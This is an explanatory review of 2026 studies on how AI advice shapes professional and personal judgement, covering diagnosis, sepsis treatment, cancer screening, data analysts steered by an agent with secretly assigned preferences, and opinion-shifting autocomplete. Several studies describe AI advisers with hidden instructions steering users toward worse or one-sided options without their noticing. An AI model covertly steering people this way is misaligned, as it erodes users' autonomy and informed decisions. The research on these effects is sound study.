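In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how faulty advice from a language model affects physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had 20 hours of training in using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. This group scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about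 85% for the group with unaltered suggestions.

The training therefore did not eliminate the physicians' automation bias. It may have reduced the bias, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. The trial also had no group without AI, so it shows that bad advice led to worse diagnoses than good advice, but not how the physicians would have done alone.

A diagnosis is often either right or wrong, but physicians can follow part of a treatment recommendation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this with 228 US critical care physicians. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

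The researchers first evaluated their AI system on the records of 6,928 patients. Its recommendations looked better overall than the treatments the patients had received, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case, such as those with many abnormal test results. The experiment used six complex cases. Each physician saw four to six of them and handled one without AI. For the others, one group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and a third saw one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment in advance, without seeing the AI's output.

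| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No form of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no AI. A single recommendation led to significantly better choices than advice on which options to avoid. This surprised the researchers, who had expected less directive advice to protect physicians' own reasoning. Physicians given a single recommendation also did far better than if they had simply followed it.

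To find out how, Sivaraman and colleagues placed the treatments on a grid, with fluid on one side and vasopressors on the other, and sorted the physicians' choices into three types:

- A "Mentioned" choice is a treatment that the AI named.
- An "Adjacent" choice matches a named treatment on one side of the grid and is one step away on the other. If the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, giving the same fluid with one vasopressor is Adjacent.
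- "Other" covers everything else.

Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI. The increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations, which suggests some automation bias. Adjacent choices, however, fell from 48.7% without AI to 21.3% with it when the recommendation was good, and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two shifts was highly significant. When the recommendation was poor, Adjacent choices were also much more likely than Other choices to be top-rated.

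Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They think physicians who disagreed with a recommendation reconsidered the case and then moved part of the way towards it. Only seven of the 158 physicians who left comments said anything to support this, including one who said the AI "made me spend more time thinking about the patient". With just six cases, the benefit also depends heavily on where the best treatments happened to be. If they had been further from the AI's poor recommendations, moving part of the way would have helped less.

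The override rates from the chatbot puzzles don't capture this kind of influence because they treat every answer as either accepted or rejected. A physician who keeps the recommended fluid and adds a drug would count as rejecting the advice, even though it shaped the decision. Such influence can leave the physician's autonomy intact or even strengthen it, if the advice prompts a fresh look at the patient, but it can also make a good plan worse.

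### Better results for patients, weaker skills in doctors

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. Radiologists with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% when two radiologists read each scan without AI, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though this difference could be due to chance.

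This doesn't conflict with the Polish study, because the Swedish trial measured radiologists with their AI, and Budzyń and colleagues measured doctors without theirs. Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the AI is available. Let *b* be the detection rate before AI arrived, *a* the rate with AI and *u* the rate without it afterwards. If the AI is on for a share *p* of examinations, the average rate is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*u*. When *a* is higher than *b*, this average exceeds the old rate *b* if

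*p* > (*b* − *u*)/(*a* − *u*).

Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28% of examinations before AI was introduced, and now find them in 33% with AI and 22% without it. Patients as a group are better off if AI is used in more than about 55% of examinations. If it is used in 90%, the average detection rate is about 32%, but the tenth of patients examined without it are worse off than before. At the rates measured in Poland, even using AI in every examination would not have restored the old detection rate of 28.4%, because the rate with AI was lower than that.

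Budzyń and colleagues add that randomized trials may exaggerate the benefit of AI in colonoscopy. In these trials, the same doctors often work both with and without AI, so they may perform worse without it than they did before they started using it. This concern also applies to the Swedish trial if the same radiologists read scans for both groups.

A large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026), avoids this problem. It compared 42 veterans' health facilities that received AI devices at random with 97 that were still waiting for them, where doctors had no AI to get used to. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the facilities with AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The gain was in adenomas only, and Dominitz and colleagues say the effects on cancer and on doctors'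 unaided skills remain undetermined. No randomized trial has yet shown that AI in colonoscopy prevents bowel cancers or deaths.

The formula also treats the rate with AI as fixed, but that rate would fall if deskilled clinicians caught fewer of the AI's errors. The Swedish trial did not test the radiologists' unaided skill. According to a January 2026 report by the news service ecancer, interim results had shown that AI cut their reading workload by 44%, which also means they got less practice.

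Some lost skills do stop mattering. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, they no longer needed to, because the newer techniques could also deal with many of the complications. Physicians using the sepsis system still needed their own judgement, especially in complex cases, where its recommendations were weakest.

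## Analysts whose AI agent was given a random preference

Researchers can measure the effect of bad advice about film details or bowel growths by counting errors, because those questions have right answers. Many professional decisions have no right answer, such as when an economist has two sound ways to measure productivity and later events won't prove either wrong. An adviser can still determine which one the economist chooses, but counting errors won't reveal that influence.

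Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) used another method to measure this influence in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*. They had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent, a system that writes code, runs it and reports on the results. For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour, and the analysts didn't know this. The agent was Claude Code, made by Anthropic, which also ran the trial. The trial tested the usual assumption, described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

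### The farm advisory programme

The analysts worked for an invented client, the Greenfields farming cooperative, which subsidised an advisory service for its members. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to extend the service to all farms or end it, and required a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4% to extend it. The board did not say how to measure productivity. The analysts had only records of what the farms had done, and farms that chose to sign up may have differed from the others from the start.

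To reach an estimate, each analyst had to make four choices, and then a recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | crop yield per hectare | yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | difference-in-differences | levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | enrolled farms | the full membership |
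| Weighting | every farm counts equally | farms count by production |
| Recommendation | roll out | discontinue |

Difference-in-differences takes the change over time among the enrolled farms and subtracts the change among the rest. It gives the right answer if both groups would have changed by the same amount without enrollment. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for their recorded differences, which works if the records cover every difference that matters.

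The choice of weighting can change the conclusion. Suppose nine small farms each gain 5% from the service, while one large farm, which grows 60% of the crop, gains 1%. The average gain is 4.6% if every farm counts equally, which is enough to satisfy the board, but 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 1% = 2.6% if farms are weighted by production, which is not enough. Both calculations are correct, and the choice between them depends partly on whether the cooperative cares more about its typical member or its total harvest.

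新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese press account of the trial, reports that each of the four choices could move the estimate by several percentage points. It also reports that all the participants could program in Python or R and had passed a test on causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies what causes what. About 65% had a graduate degree or at least six years' experience, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert.

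According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its assigned option on each decision, stay honest, falsify nothing and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts worked with it for about an hour.

### What the coin flips reveal

A coin flip has no connection with an analyst's training or with the data. If analysts whose agent favours option A choose A more often than analysts whose agent favours B, the agent's preference must be the cause. Let *p* be the share who choose A when the agent favours A, and *q* the share who choose A when it favours B. The effect of the preference is *p* − *q*. With equal numbers in the two groups, the share of all analysts who go along with their agent is

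*f* = ½[*p* + (1 − *q*)], so *p* − *q* = 2*f* − 1.

If the agent had no influence, *f* would be 50% and the effect would be zero. On the four analytical choices, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, so the effect was about 72 percentage points.

Although 86% of decisions matched the agent's preference, that preference changed the outcome of roughly 36% of them, compared with what the analysts would have chosen if the agent had expressed no preference. This estimate assumes that nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent. In that case, 72% of decisions depended on the coin, and in the other 28% the analyst would have made the same choice whichever way it fell. Half of that 28% matched the agent's preference by luck, which brings the total to 86%. In about half of the 72%, the coin happened to match what the analyst would have chosen anyway, which leaves about 36% that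 the preference changed.

Analysts who had already stated a view switched sides 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. These figures probably rest on a few dozen decisions at most, because in 77% of decisions the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a side. Herdağdelen and colleagues think many analysts had no opinion yet at that point.

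The agent's random preference had a much smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, shifting it by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069). Analysts were also 23 points more likely to make a recommendation that conflicted with their own estimate when the agent favoured that recommendation, but this difference could also be due to chance (*p* = 0.110). With only 50 people, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

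The earlier choices may have mattered more to the recommendation than anything the agent said about it directly. In an analysis outside the registered plan, a rule based on the coin flips for the four choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. A rule fitted to so few people can look more accurate than it is. Still, the link has a simple explanation, because the board had set a threshold and the four choices could push the estimate above or below it. An analyst could compare the estimate with the threshold independently and still reach a conclusion that depended largely on the coin flips.

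### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. None of the analysts suspected that someone had assigned the agent its preferences. Those who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as the rest.

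KIberblick's headline means "Professionals follow the agent without noticing", which goes a little further than this evidence. People who have to justify a choice normally give reasons without saying where they got them. An analyst might defend difference-in-differences without mentioning the agent, but still readily admit that the agent had suggested it if someone asked. The ownership rating isn't clearly wrong either, because it was about the recommendation, and the agent's stated preference had little measurable effect on that.

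Some of the repeated arguments may also be ones that any trained analyst would give. It would help to know how often analysts who chose the same option against their agent's advice gave the same reasons. The near-verbatim answers are better evidence that analysts took their reasons from the agent.

People gave inaccurate accounts of what had influenced them long before there were AI agents. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, in which an initial number pulls people's later estimates towards it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, recounts an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average, but the listed price influenced their valuations as much as it did those of undergraduates. The students admitted that the price had affected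 them, but most of the estate agents denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement.

The estate agents' explanation could not have been complete, because the researchers had changed only the listed price. The analysts' explanations are incomplete in a similar way. An analyst who says that yield per hectare is the clearer measure may believe it and may have chosen it for that reason. But if the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have heard a good argument for yield per unit of cost, chosen that and given the new argument as the reason. However, an honest argument gives an analyst some reason to prefer a method, whereas a listed price gives a professional valuer little reason to change a valuation.

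Users may not notice even when an adviser works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues on financial and emotional decisions. Each decision had four options, one of which was designed to be the best. Some of the 233 participants consulted one of two AI advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option. These advisers shifted preferences towards the worse option by up to 38 points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the financial decisions, 86.8% and 78.9% of users still called the two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral one.

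### Persuasion or deference

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts "were persuaded or went along". This matters for autonomy because an analyst who was persuaded still made the judgement, while one who went along deferred to the agent. Deference is hard to justify on a question with no right answer, because an adviser can't build up a track record on it.

Some of the evidence suggests that the agent persuaded analysts. It gave reasons, many analysts repeated them, and some, after hearing them, changed a view they had already stated. But in 39% of the decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent also rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so even analysts who judged its reasons carefully usually heard a good case for only one side.

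Some analysts may have seen both methods as acceptable and taken the one they were offered because they had no preference. That would be reasonable if the choice didn't affect the result, but these choices could decide whether the programme survived.

Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the arguments as well as the preference. Suppose an agent stated its preference without giving reasons, and analysts followed it 70% of the time. By the formula above, the preference alone would have an effect of 40 points, and the arguments would account for the other 32. If weak arguments worked as well as strong ones, that would also suggest deference.

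Researchers could also remove the agent and give analysts new data for which their chosen method was clearly unsuitable. Analysts who had been persuaded by the reasons for the method should notice that those reasons no longer apply. Those who had only gone along with the agent might repeat the method out of habit, as Vicente and Matute's participants repeated a biased system's errors, or have no idea which method to use. Researchers could also ask analysts to make the best case for the option they had rejected, which should be fairly easy for those who had weighed both sides.

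### How far the result extends

The trial covered a single task with synthetic data, and the outcome affected no real farms. Analysts with a real client might have argued more, or asked the board what it meant by productivity. The analysts in the trial knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had at most two years' experience in analysis. 新智元 calls them top experts in its headline, which is an exaggeration. An agricultural economist who has argued about yield measures for years would probably have started with firmer views.

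The researchers publicly registered their analysis plan, but only after the first 17 participants had begun. Registering a plan normally stops researchers from choosing their tests after seeing the results. The delay matters most for the borderline findings, since it seems unlikely to explain a 72-point effect.

According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, research experience, self-rated expertise, education and trust in AI did not reliably affect how easily participants were influenced, though a sample of 50 is small for such comparisons. Iqbal (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, reports a more encouraging result from 20 professionals who used the same AI agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to break up the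 task and check the agent's work. Both results could be right, because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but may not help much when the agent proposes a valid one.

Another objection is that the researchers told the agent to take sides, and an ordinary agent may not do so as firmly. Ordinary agents do have preferences, though. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigning it any, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. It is less clear how strongly it would have argued for them.

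The agent also seems to have been useful. Eleven other analysts chose to work without it, and six of their analyses (55%) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with three of the 50 (6%) done with it. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes compared with 65. Chance would rarely produce such a large gap in flaws, but because these analysts chose their own group, they may have been less skilled, or less used to the software, than those who accepted the agent's help. The comparison therefore can't show how much the agent improved the work.

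The agent plausibly did improve the analysts' accuracy, since current agents write good code. If so, the analysts became more accurate but gave up much of their say over questions that accuracy doesn't settle. A reviewer who looked only for mistakes would notice only the improvement. Turner similarly notes that a data analysis can look sound even though it depends on judgement calls its author barely considered.

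### Many teams with one model

In the trial, a coin flip set each agent's preference, so the agents influenced different analysts in different directions and the effects largely cancelled out across the group. Preferences aren't randomized in ordinary use. If many teams use the same model with the same defaults, it will influence them all in the same direction.

Suppose twenty teams analyse the Greenfields data and, working alone, would split evenly on each of four independent choices. About ten teams would choose any given option, and the chance that a team chose a specific combination of all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Now suppose they all use a model with fixed defaults and follow them 86% of the time. About 17 of the 20 teams would pick the default on each choice, and the chance that a team adopted all four defaults would be 0.86⁴, or about 55%.

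A board that received twenty reports would see most of them agree and might conclude that the data strongly supported the result, even though much of the agreement would come from the model. Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of this kind of false consensus, especially in research on AI safety. If researchers use a model to help evaluate AI systems, its preferences could affect what they measure and how they interpret ambiguous results. Readers could still take the researchers' signatures as a sign of an independent check.

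Human analysts also share defaults, which they pick up from the same textbooks, their supervisors and the conventions of their field. Some uniformity is useful because it makes results easier to compare. But critics can read a textbook convention and challenge it, whereas a model's preference appears in thousands of separate conversations, and the trial suggests that few of the resulting reports would mention it. A new version of the model could also change the preference for every team at once.

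The same agents could make the problem easier to see. Four choices with two options each give only sixteen possible analyses, and an agent can run all of them quickly. The board would then learn whether the case for the programme depended on how someone chose to count the farms. Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents ask for the user's view first or argue both sides.

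## Writers whose AI assistant favoured one side

The agent in the Greenfields trial gave analysts reasons for the options it favoured. A writing assistant that finishes people's sentences can influence them without giving reasons, by suggesting some opinions more often than others. Researchers have tested this by making an assistant favour one side of a public issue and then asking people who had written with it for their own views.

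Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that ran on GPT-3, an early large language model. When they stopped typing for about a second and a half, it suggested a continuation, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the assistant praise social media for one group and criticise it for the other. With only one instruction at the start, the model tended to follow writers who argued firmly for the opposite side, so the researchers inserted another just before each writer's latest sentence.

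Independent judges then labelled the sentences in the posts by whether they praised or criticised social media. Unaided writers praised it in 28% of their sentences and criticised it in 38%. People with favourable suggestions were about twice as likely as unaided writers to praise it, and people with critical suggestions were about twice as likely to criticise it. In a survey after the task, 45% of people with favourable suggestions said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

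Psychologists often express such differences as Cohen's *d* (distinct from the sensitivity measure *d′*), the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If opinions follow a normal curve, a random person from the group with the higher average has a Φ(*d*/√2) chance of scoring above a random person from the other group, which is 50% when there is no effect. For the posts, *d* was about 0.5, which gives 64%. For the later opinions, it was 0.22 with favourable suggestions and 0.19 with critical ones, which gives about 56% and 55%. The posts changed more than twice as much as the opinions did, so readers would have tended to overestimate how much the writers' opinions had changed.

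Few writers noticed that the assistant favoured one side. Only 10% of those who shared that view disagreed that the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", compared with 30% of those who held the opposing view. These figures may slightly exaggerate how many writers were unaware, because someone can recognise a suggestion as one-sided and still find it reasonable. But most writers also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Only about 20% of those who disagreed with its side thought it had inspired or changed their argument, compared with 34% of those who agreed.

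Jakesch and colleagues sorted people into these groups by asking them after the task what they had thought before it. The suggestions had slightly shifted those answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation. People who misremember their earlier opinion this way will find it harder to notice that it has changed.

### A larger test, with warnings

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger follow-up that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had autocomplete suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and some first read a fixed list of the AI's arguments. On a five-point scale, the people with autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's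 side than those who wrote alone. If the standard deviation was between 1 and 1.5 points, *d* was roughly 0.3 to 0.5, larger than in the social media experiment.

About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. Differences between those who accepted suggestions and those who refused them probably don't explain this. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the suggestions accepted fewer of them. Those who accepted none therefore probably included more opponents of testing than the unaided group did, which would have made the shift look smaller.

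The second experiment (1,097 people) covered the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view" and the assistant continued that the death penalty should be illegal because the US constitution forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The researchers had recorded everyone's opinions weeks earlier, so they didn't have to rely on people's memories. Writers who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's side, while writers without them did not move. Science News reports that about three-quarters of the people with AI called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

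The team expected a warning to help, since similar warnings have made people more resistant to misinformation. They told some participants before the task, and others straight after it, that the suggestions were biased. Neither group shifted any less than people who got no warning, and team member Mor Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that "nothing helped".

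These warnings may have failed because a writer who learns that the suggestions were one-sided still doesn't know how far her own opinion has moved, so she can't correct for it. She may also reasonably think that a biased source can make a good argument. General warnings did reduce copying in Vicente and Matute's experiments with tissue samples, but those participants had a rule they could use to check the AI.

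These opinions are all about single issues. A woman might turn against the death penalty because a suggestion reminded her of wrongful convictions, and still care about justice as much as before. The researchers asked for opinions soon after the writing task, and they don't know whether the shift lasts for weeks or builds up with repeated use. Naaman told Science News that swinging an election could take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That is true of close elections, but an answer given minutes after writing an essay is weak evidence of how someone will vote months later.

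### Writing in response to suggestions

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied the writing process itself. They interviewed 19 people immediately after they had written about social media with an assistant that favoured one side, replaying each session to ask what the person had been thinking at particular moments. They also analysed the recorded keystrokes from 1,291 of the sessions in the 2023 experiment, so the two studies share much of their data. Several researchers worked on both of them and on the *Science Advances* study.

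Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. The interviewees did this too, recalling friends they had made online or a wife who had lost friends over politics. When they paused to think, a suggestion appeared. One of them described the effect as "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." Bhat and colleagues conclude that the writers had begun to consider whether they agreed with the suggestion instead of working out what they thought.

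Writers could easily agree with suggestions that didn't fit what they had planned to write. One man had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". Writers then reworded what they had accepted or added an example from their own lives, usually without changing the main idea. Most felt in control throughout because they could reject or edit anything. But they could not choose which ideas the assistant showed them, and few seem to have considered what it left out.

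The keystroke data fit this account. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. People were randomly assigned to an assistant, so the suggestions must have caused these differences. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic was also associated with 3.97 times higher odds of writing about it, and with 1.65 times higher odds of mentioning it in sentences the person typed without help. These two figures are harder to interpret because a person's text also influences the suggestions. Someone who has just begun to write about loneliness will get suggestions about loneliness, because the assistant continues their text.

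### Why opinions moved

People may have accepted the suggestions to save effort, which seems to explain part of the change in the posts. Jakesch and colleagues scored each post from −1 (against social media) to 1 (in favour). The assistant's slant moved scores by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But saving effort can't explain why people later gave different answers in a survey, or why those who accepted no text changed their opinions. The assistant also didn't save much effort. According to Bhat and colleagues, writers took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, because they spent so much time reading suggestions.

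Another possibility is that the suggestions contained arguments that were new to the writers. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this is the full explanation, because new arguments should change an essay gradually, but the tilt was already present in the first sentence. That is fairly weak evidence, since the first suggestion could have contained a persuasive argument. The fixed list in the *Science Advances* study is a better test. It contained the same arguments but had less effect than the autocomplete, so how people encountered the arguments mattered. Even so, people may have skimmed the list and paid more attention to suggestions that fitted the sentence they were writing.

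The third explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come to believe something by putting it into words. Williams-Ceci describes three ways this could happen. In cognitive dissonance, people feel uncomfortable about writing something they don't believe, so they change the belief to match. In self-perception, they infer what they think from what they wrote. In biased scanning, they think of one side's arguments while writing for it, and those arguments are still on their minds when someone asks for their opinion.

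There is good evidence that people can persuade themselves by writing, even without AI. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 39 laboratories asked 4,898 people to write essays. Some argued against their own view. These were students arguing for higher tuition fees, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*. Afterwards, their attitudes differed from those of people who had written on a neutral subject. Whether they felt free to refuse made no significant difference.

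Dissonance theory doesn't easily explain that last result, because it predicts more change in people who feel that they chose to write the essay. Self-perception doesn't easily explain it either, because someone who was told what to argue has little reason to treat the essay as a sign of their real opinion. Biased scanning fits best because it doesn't depend on choice. It could also explain the result for people who accepted no suggestions, if reading the suggestions was enough to bring one side's arguments to mind. But then part of the effect would come from reading rather than writing.

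The experiments so far can't separate these possibilities. A clearer test would pair each writer with a second person who watches the same text and suggestions appear but types nothing. If the writers' opinions moved further than the watchers', the difference would be due to writing.

### Assistants without a deliberate tilt

The researchers had to work to make GPT-3 keep favouring one side, so these experiments show what a biased assistant could do, not what ordinary assistants are doing. Two other studies used assistants that nobody had instructed to favour a position. Neither measured whether the writers changed their minds, but both found changes in what the texts said.

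*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. About half of the 55 had it write much of their essay. These heavy users were 68.9% more likely than people without AI to end up with an essay that took no side. They felt the essay was less creative and less in their own voice, but were just as satisfied with it. People who used the AI only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of the group without AI. However, the heavy users had chosen to rely on the AI, and people with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write for them.

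Abdulhai and colleagues also gave language models 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT existed. One student had argued that the perks did not outweigh the cons. A model instructed to correct the grammar reversed this, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model had also received an expert's comments on the draft, which may have encouraged bigger changes. A writer who expected only corrected grammar could easily miss the reversal.

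In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied political writing on a much larger scale, asking 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about proposals such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another paragraph from the writer's bullet points, finished text or rating of the proposal. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and mostly made slight changes. They preferred the AI's version to their own in 63% of cases.

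Readers who didn't know about the AI then rated the paragraphs. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions made the writers seem 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. The researchers compared readers' impressions with the writers' descriptions of themselves and found that the AI had made the impressions less accurate, which suggests that it hadn't merely expressed strong opinions that the writers had put badly.

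The shift towards extremes seems to contradict the neutral essays in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues. The results may differ because Röttger and colleagues' writers always supplied an opinion, which the AI could exaggerate, whereas someone who asks for an essay about money and happiness may not supply one.

Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme. To find out whether they had accepted paragraphs that did so because they were unaware of the effect, Röttger and colleagues repeated the task with 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a pop-up disclaimer before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Depending on the group, the disclaimer said that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their views, that it makes writing clearer and more relevant, or both. None of the disclaimers significantly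 changed how often people edited the AI's text or preferred it. Each group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but probably not a large one.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is probably not the reason. The disclaimers told people about a general tendency but gave no failure indicator, so a writer still had to judge whether a particular paragraph overstated her opinion. Many writers may also have accepted some exaggeration in return for better prose. In a further study with 769 writers, the researchers generated several AI versions of each paragraph and used the one whose predicted stance was closest to the writer's own. This cut the exaggeration by about half, but people preferred the AI's paragraph in only 49% of cases, down from 59%. People had liked how confident and clear AI made them seem, and the chosen versions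 made them seem less so.

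## Moral judgements and value priorities after talking to a chatbot

The writing experiments measured opinions on single issues such as the death penalty. Other researchers have looked for broader effects by asking people, after they talk to a chatbot, to judge moral problems or describe what matters to them. A changed judgement, like a changed opinion, does not necessarily mean that the person's values have changed.

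### The circle of values

A widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranges values in a circle. Neighbouring values are easy to pursue together, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Schwartz (2022) gives the examples of power against universalism (concern for all people and for nature) and tradition against hedonism, and holds that people everywhere experience such conflicts. According to *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, the theory began with ten values in 1992, grew to nineteen in 2012 and has held up in more than 80 countries, although results from Chinese samples have been inconsistent. The values form four groups:

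| Group | Values include | Opposite group | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | self-direction, stimulation, hedonism | Conservation | personal |
| Self-enhancement | achievement, power | Self-transcendence | personal |
| Conservation | security, conformity, tradition | Openness to change | social |
| Self-transcendence | benevolence, universalism | Self-enhancement | social |

The questionnaire built on the theory, the PVQ-RR, describes 57 imaginary people, three for each value. One description, quoted in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, is "It is important to her to care for nature". Respondents rate how much each person is like them, from 1 (not at all) to 6 (very much). Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers usually subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores. The adjusted scores measure how much the respondent cares about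 each value compared with the others. *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* notes that some recent studies criticise this step.

A person's overall ranking of values normally takes years to change. Their value priorities, the weights they give to different values in a particular judgement, vary much more with the situation.

### Three chatbots told not to recommend anything

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether an ordinary conversation with a chatbot changes these priorities. In each of three rounds, their 200 US participants read a real dilemma that someone had posted online, wrote at least 30 words of advice to that person and answered a different third of the questionnaire. One dilemma resembled that of the woman with the job offer. It concerned a better-paid job in another city and a partner who liked the couple's current city.

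The groups differed only in the second round. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The chatbots had instructions to help the user reason without recommending an action or advocating any value, and the instructions didn't name any values. The other 50, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. Nobody used AI in the first or third round.

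Rahman and colleagues preregistered the study and combined the average scores for the four groups of values (OC, SE, CO and ST, in the order of the table) into a single measure of personal focus:

*F* = (4·OC + 3·SE)/7 − (5·CO + 5·ST)/10.

The weights are the numbers of questions per group in each round. *F* is zero when personal and social values matter equally. The criticism of subtracting a person's average rating doesn't apply to *F*, because the same number is subtracted from both halves of the formula and cancels out.

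All four groups started slightly on the social side. After the conversations, *F* had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points with ChatGPT (*d* = 0.51), 0.38 with Claude (*d* = 0.46) and 0.31 with Gemini (*d* = 0.37). If the groups had started level, a random chatbot user would have had a 60% to 64% chance of showing more personal focus than a random member of the control group.

Most of the change came from self-enhancement. The change was about as large as if everyone had raised two of their three answers about achievement and power by one step. People rated their concern for others only slightly lower, so they mainly came to value personal success more.

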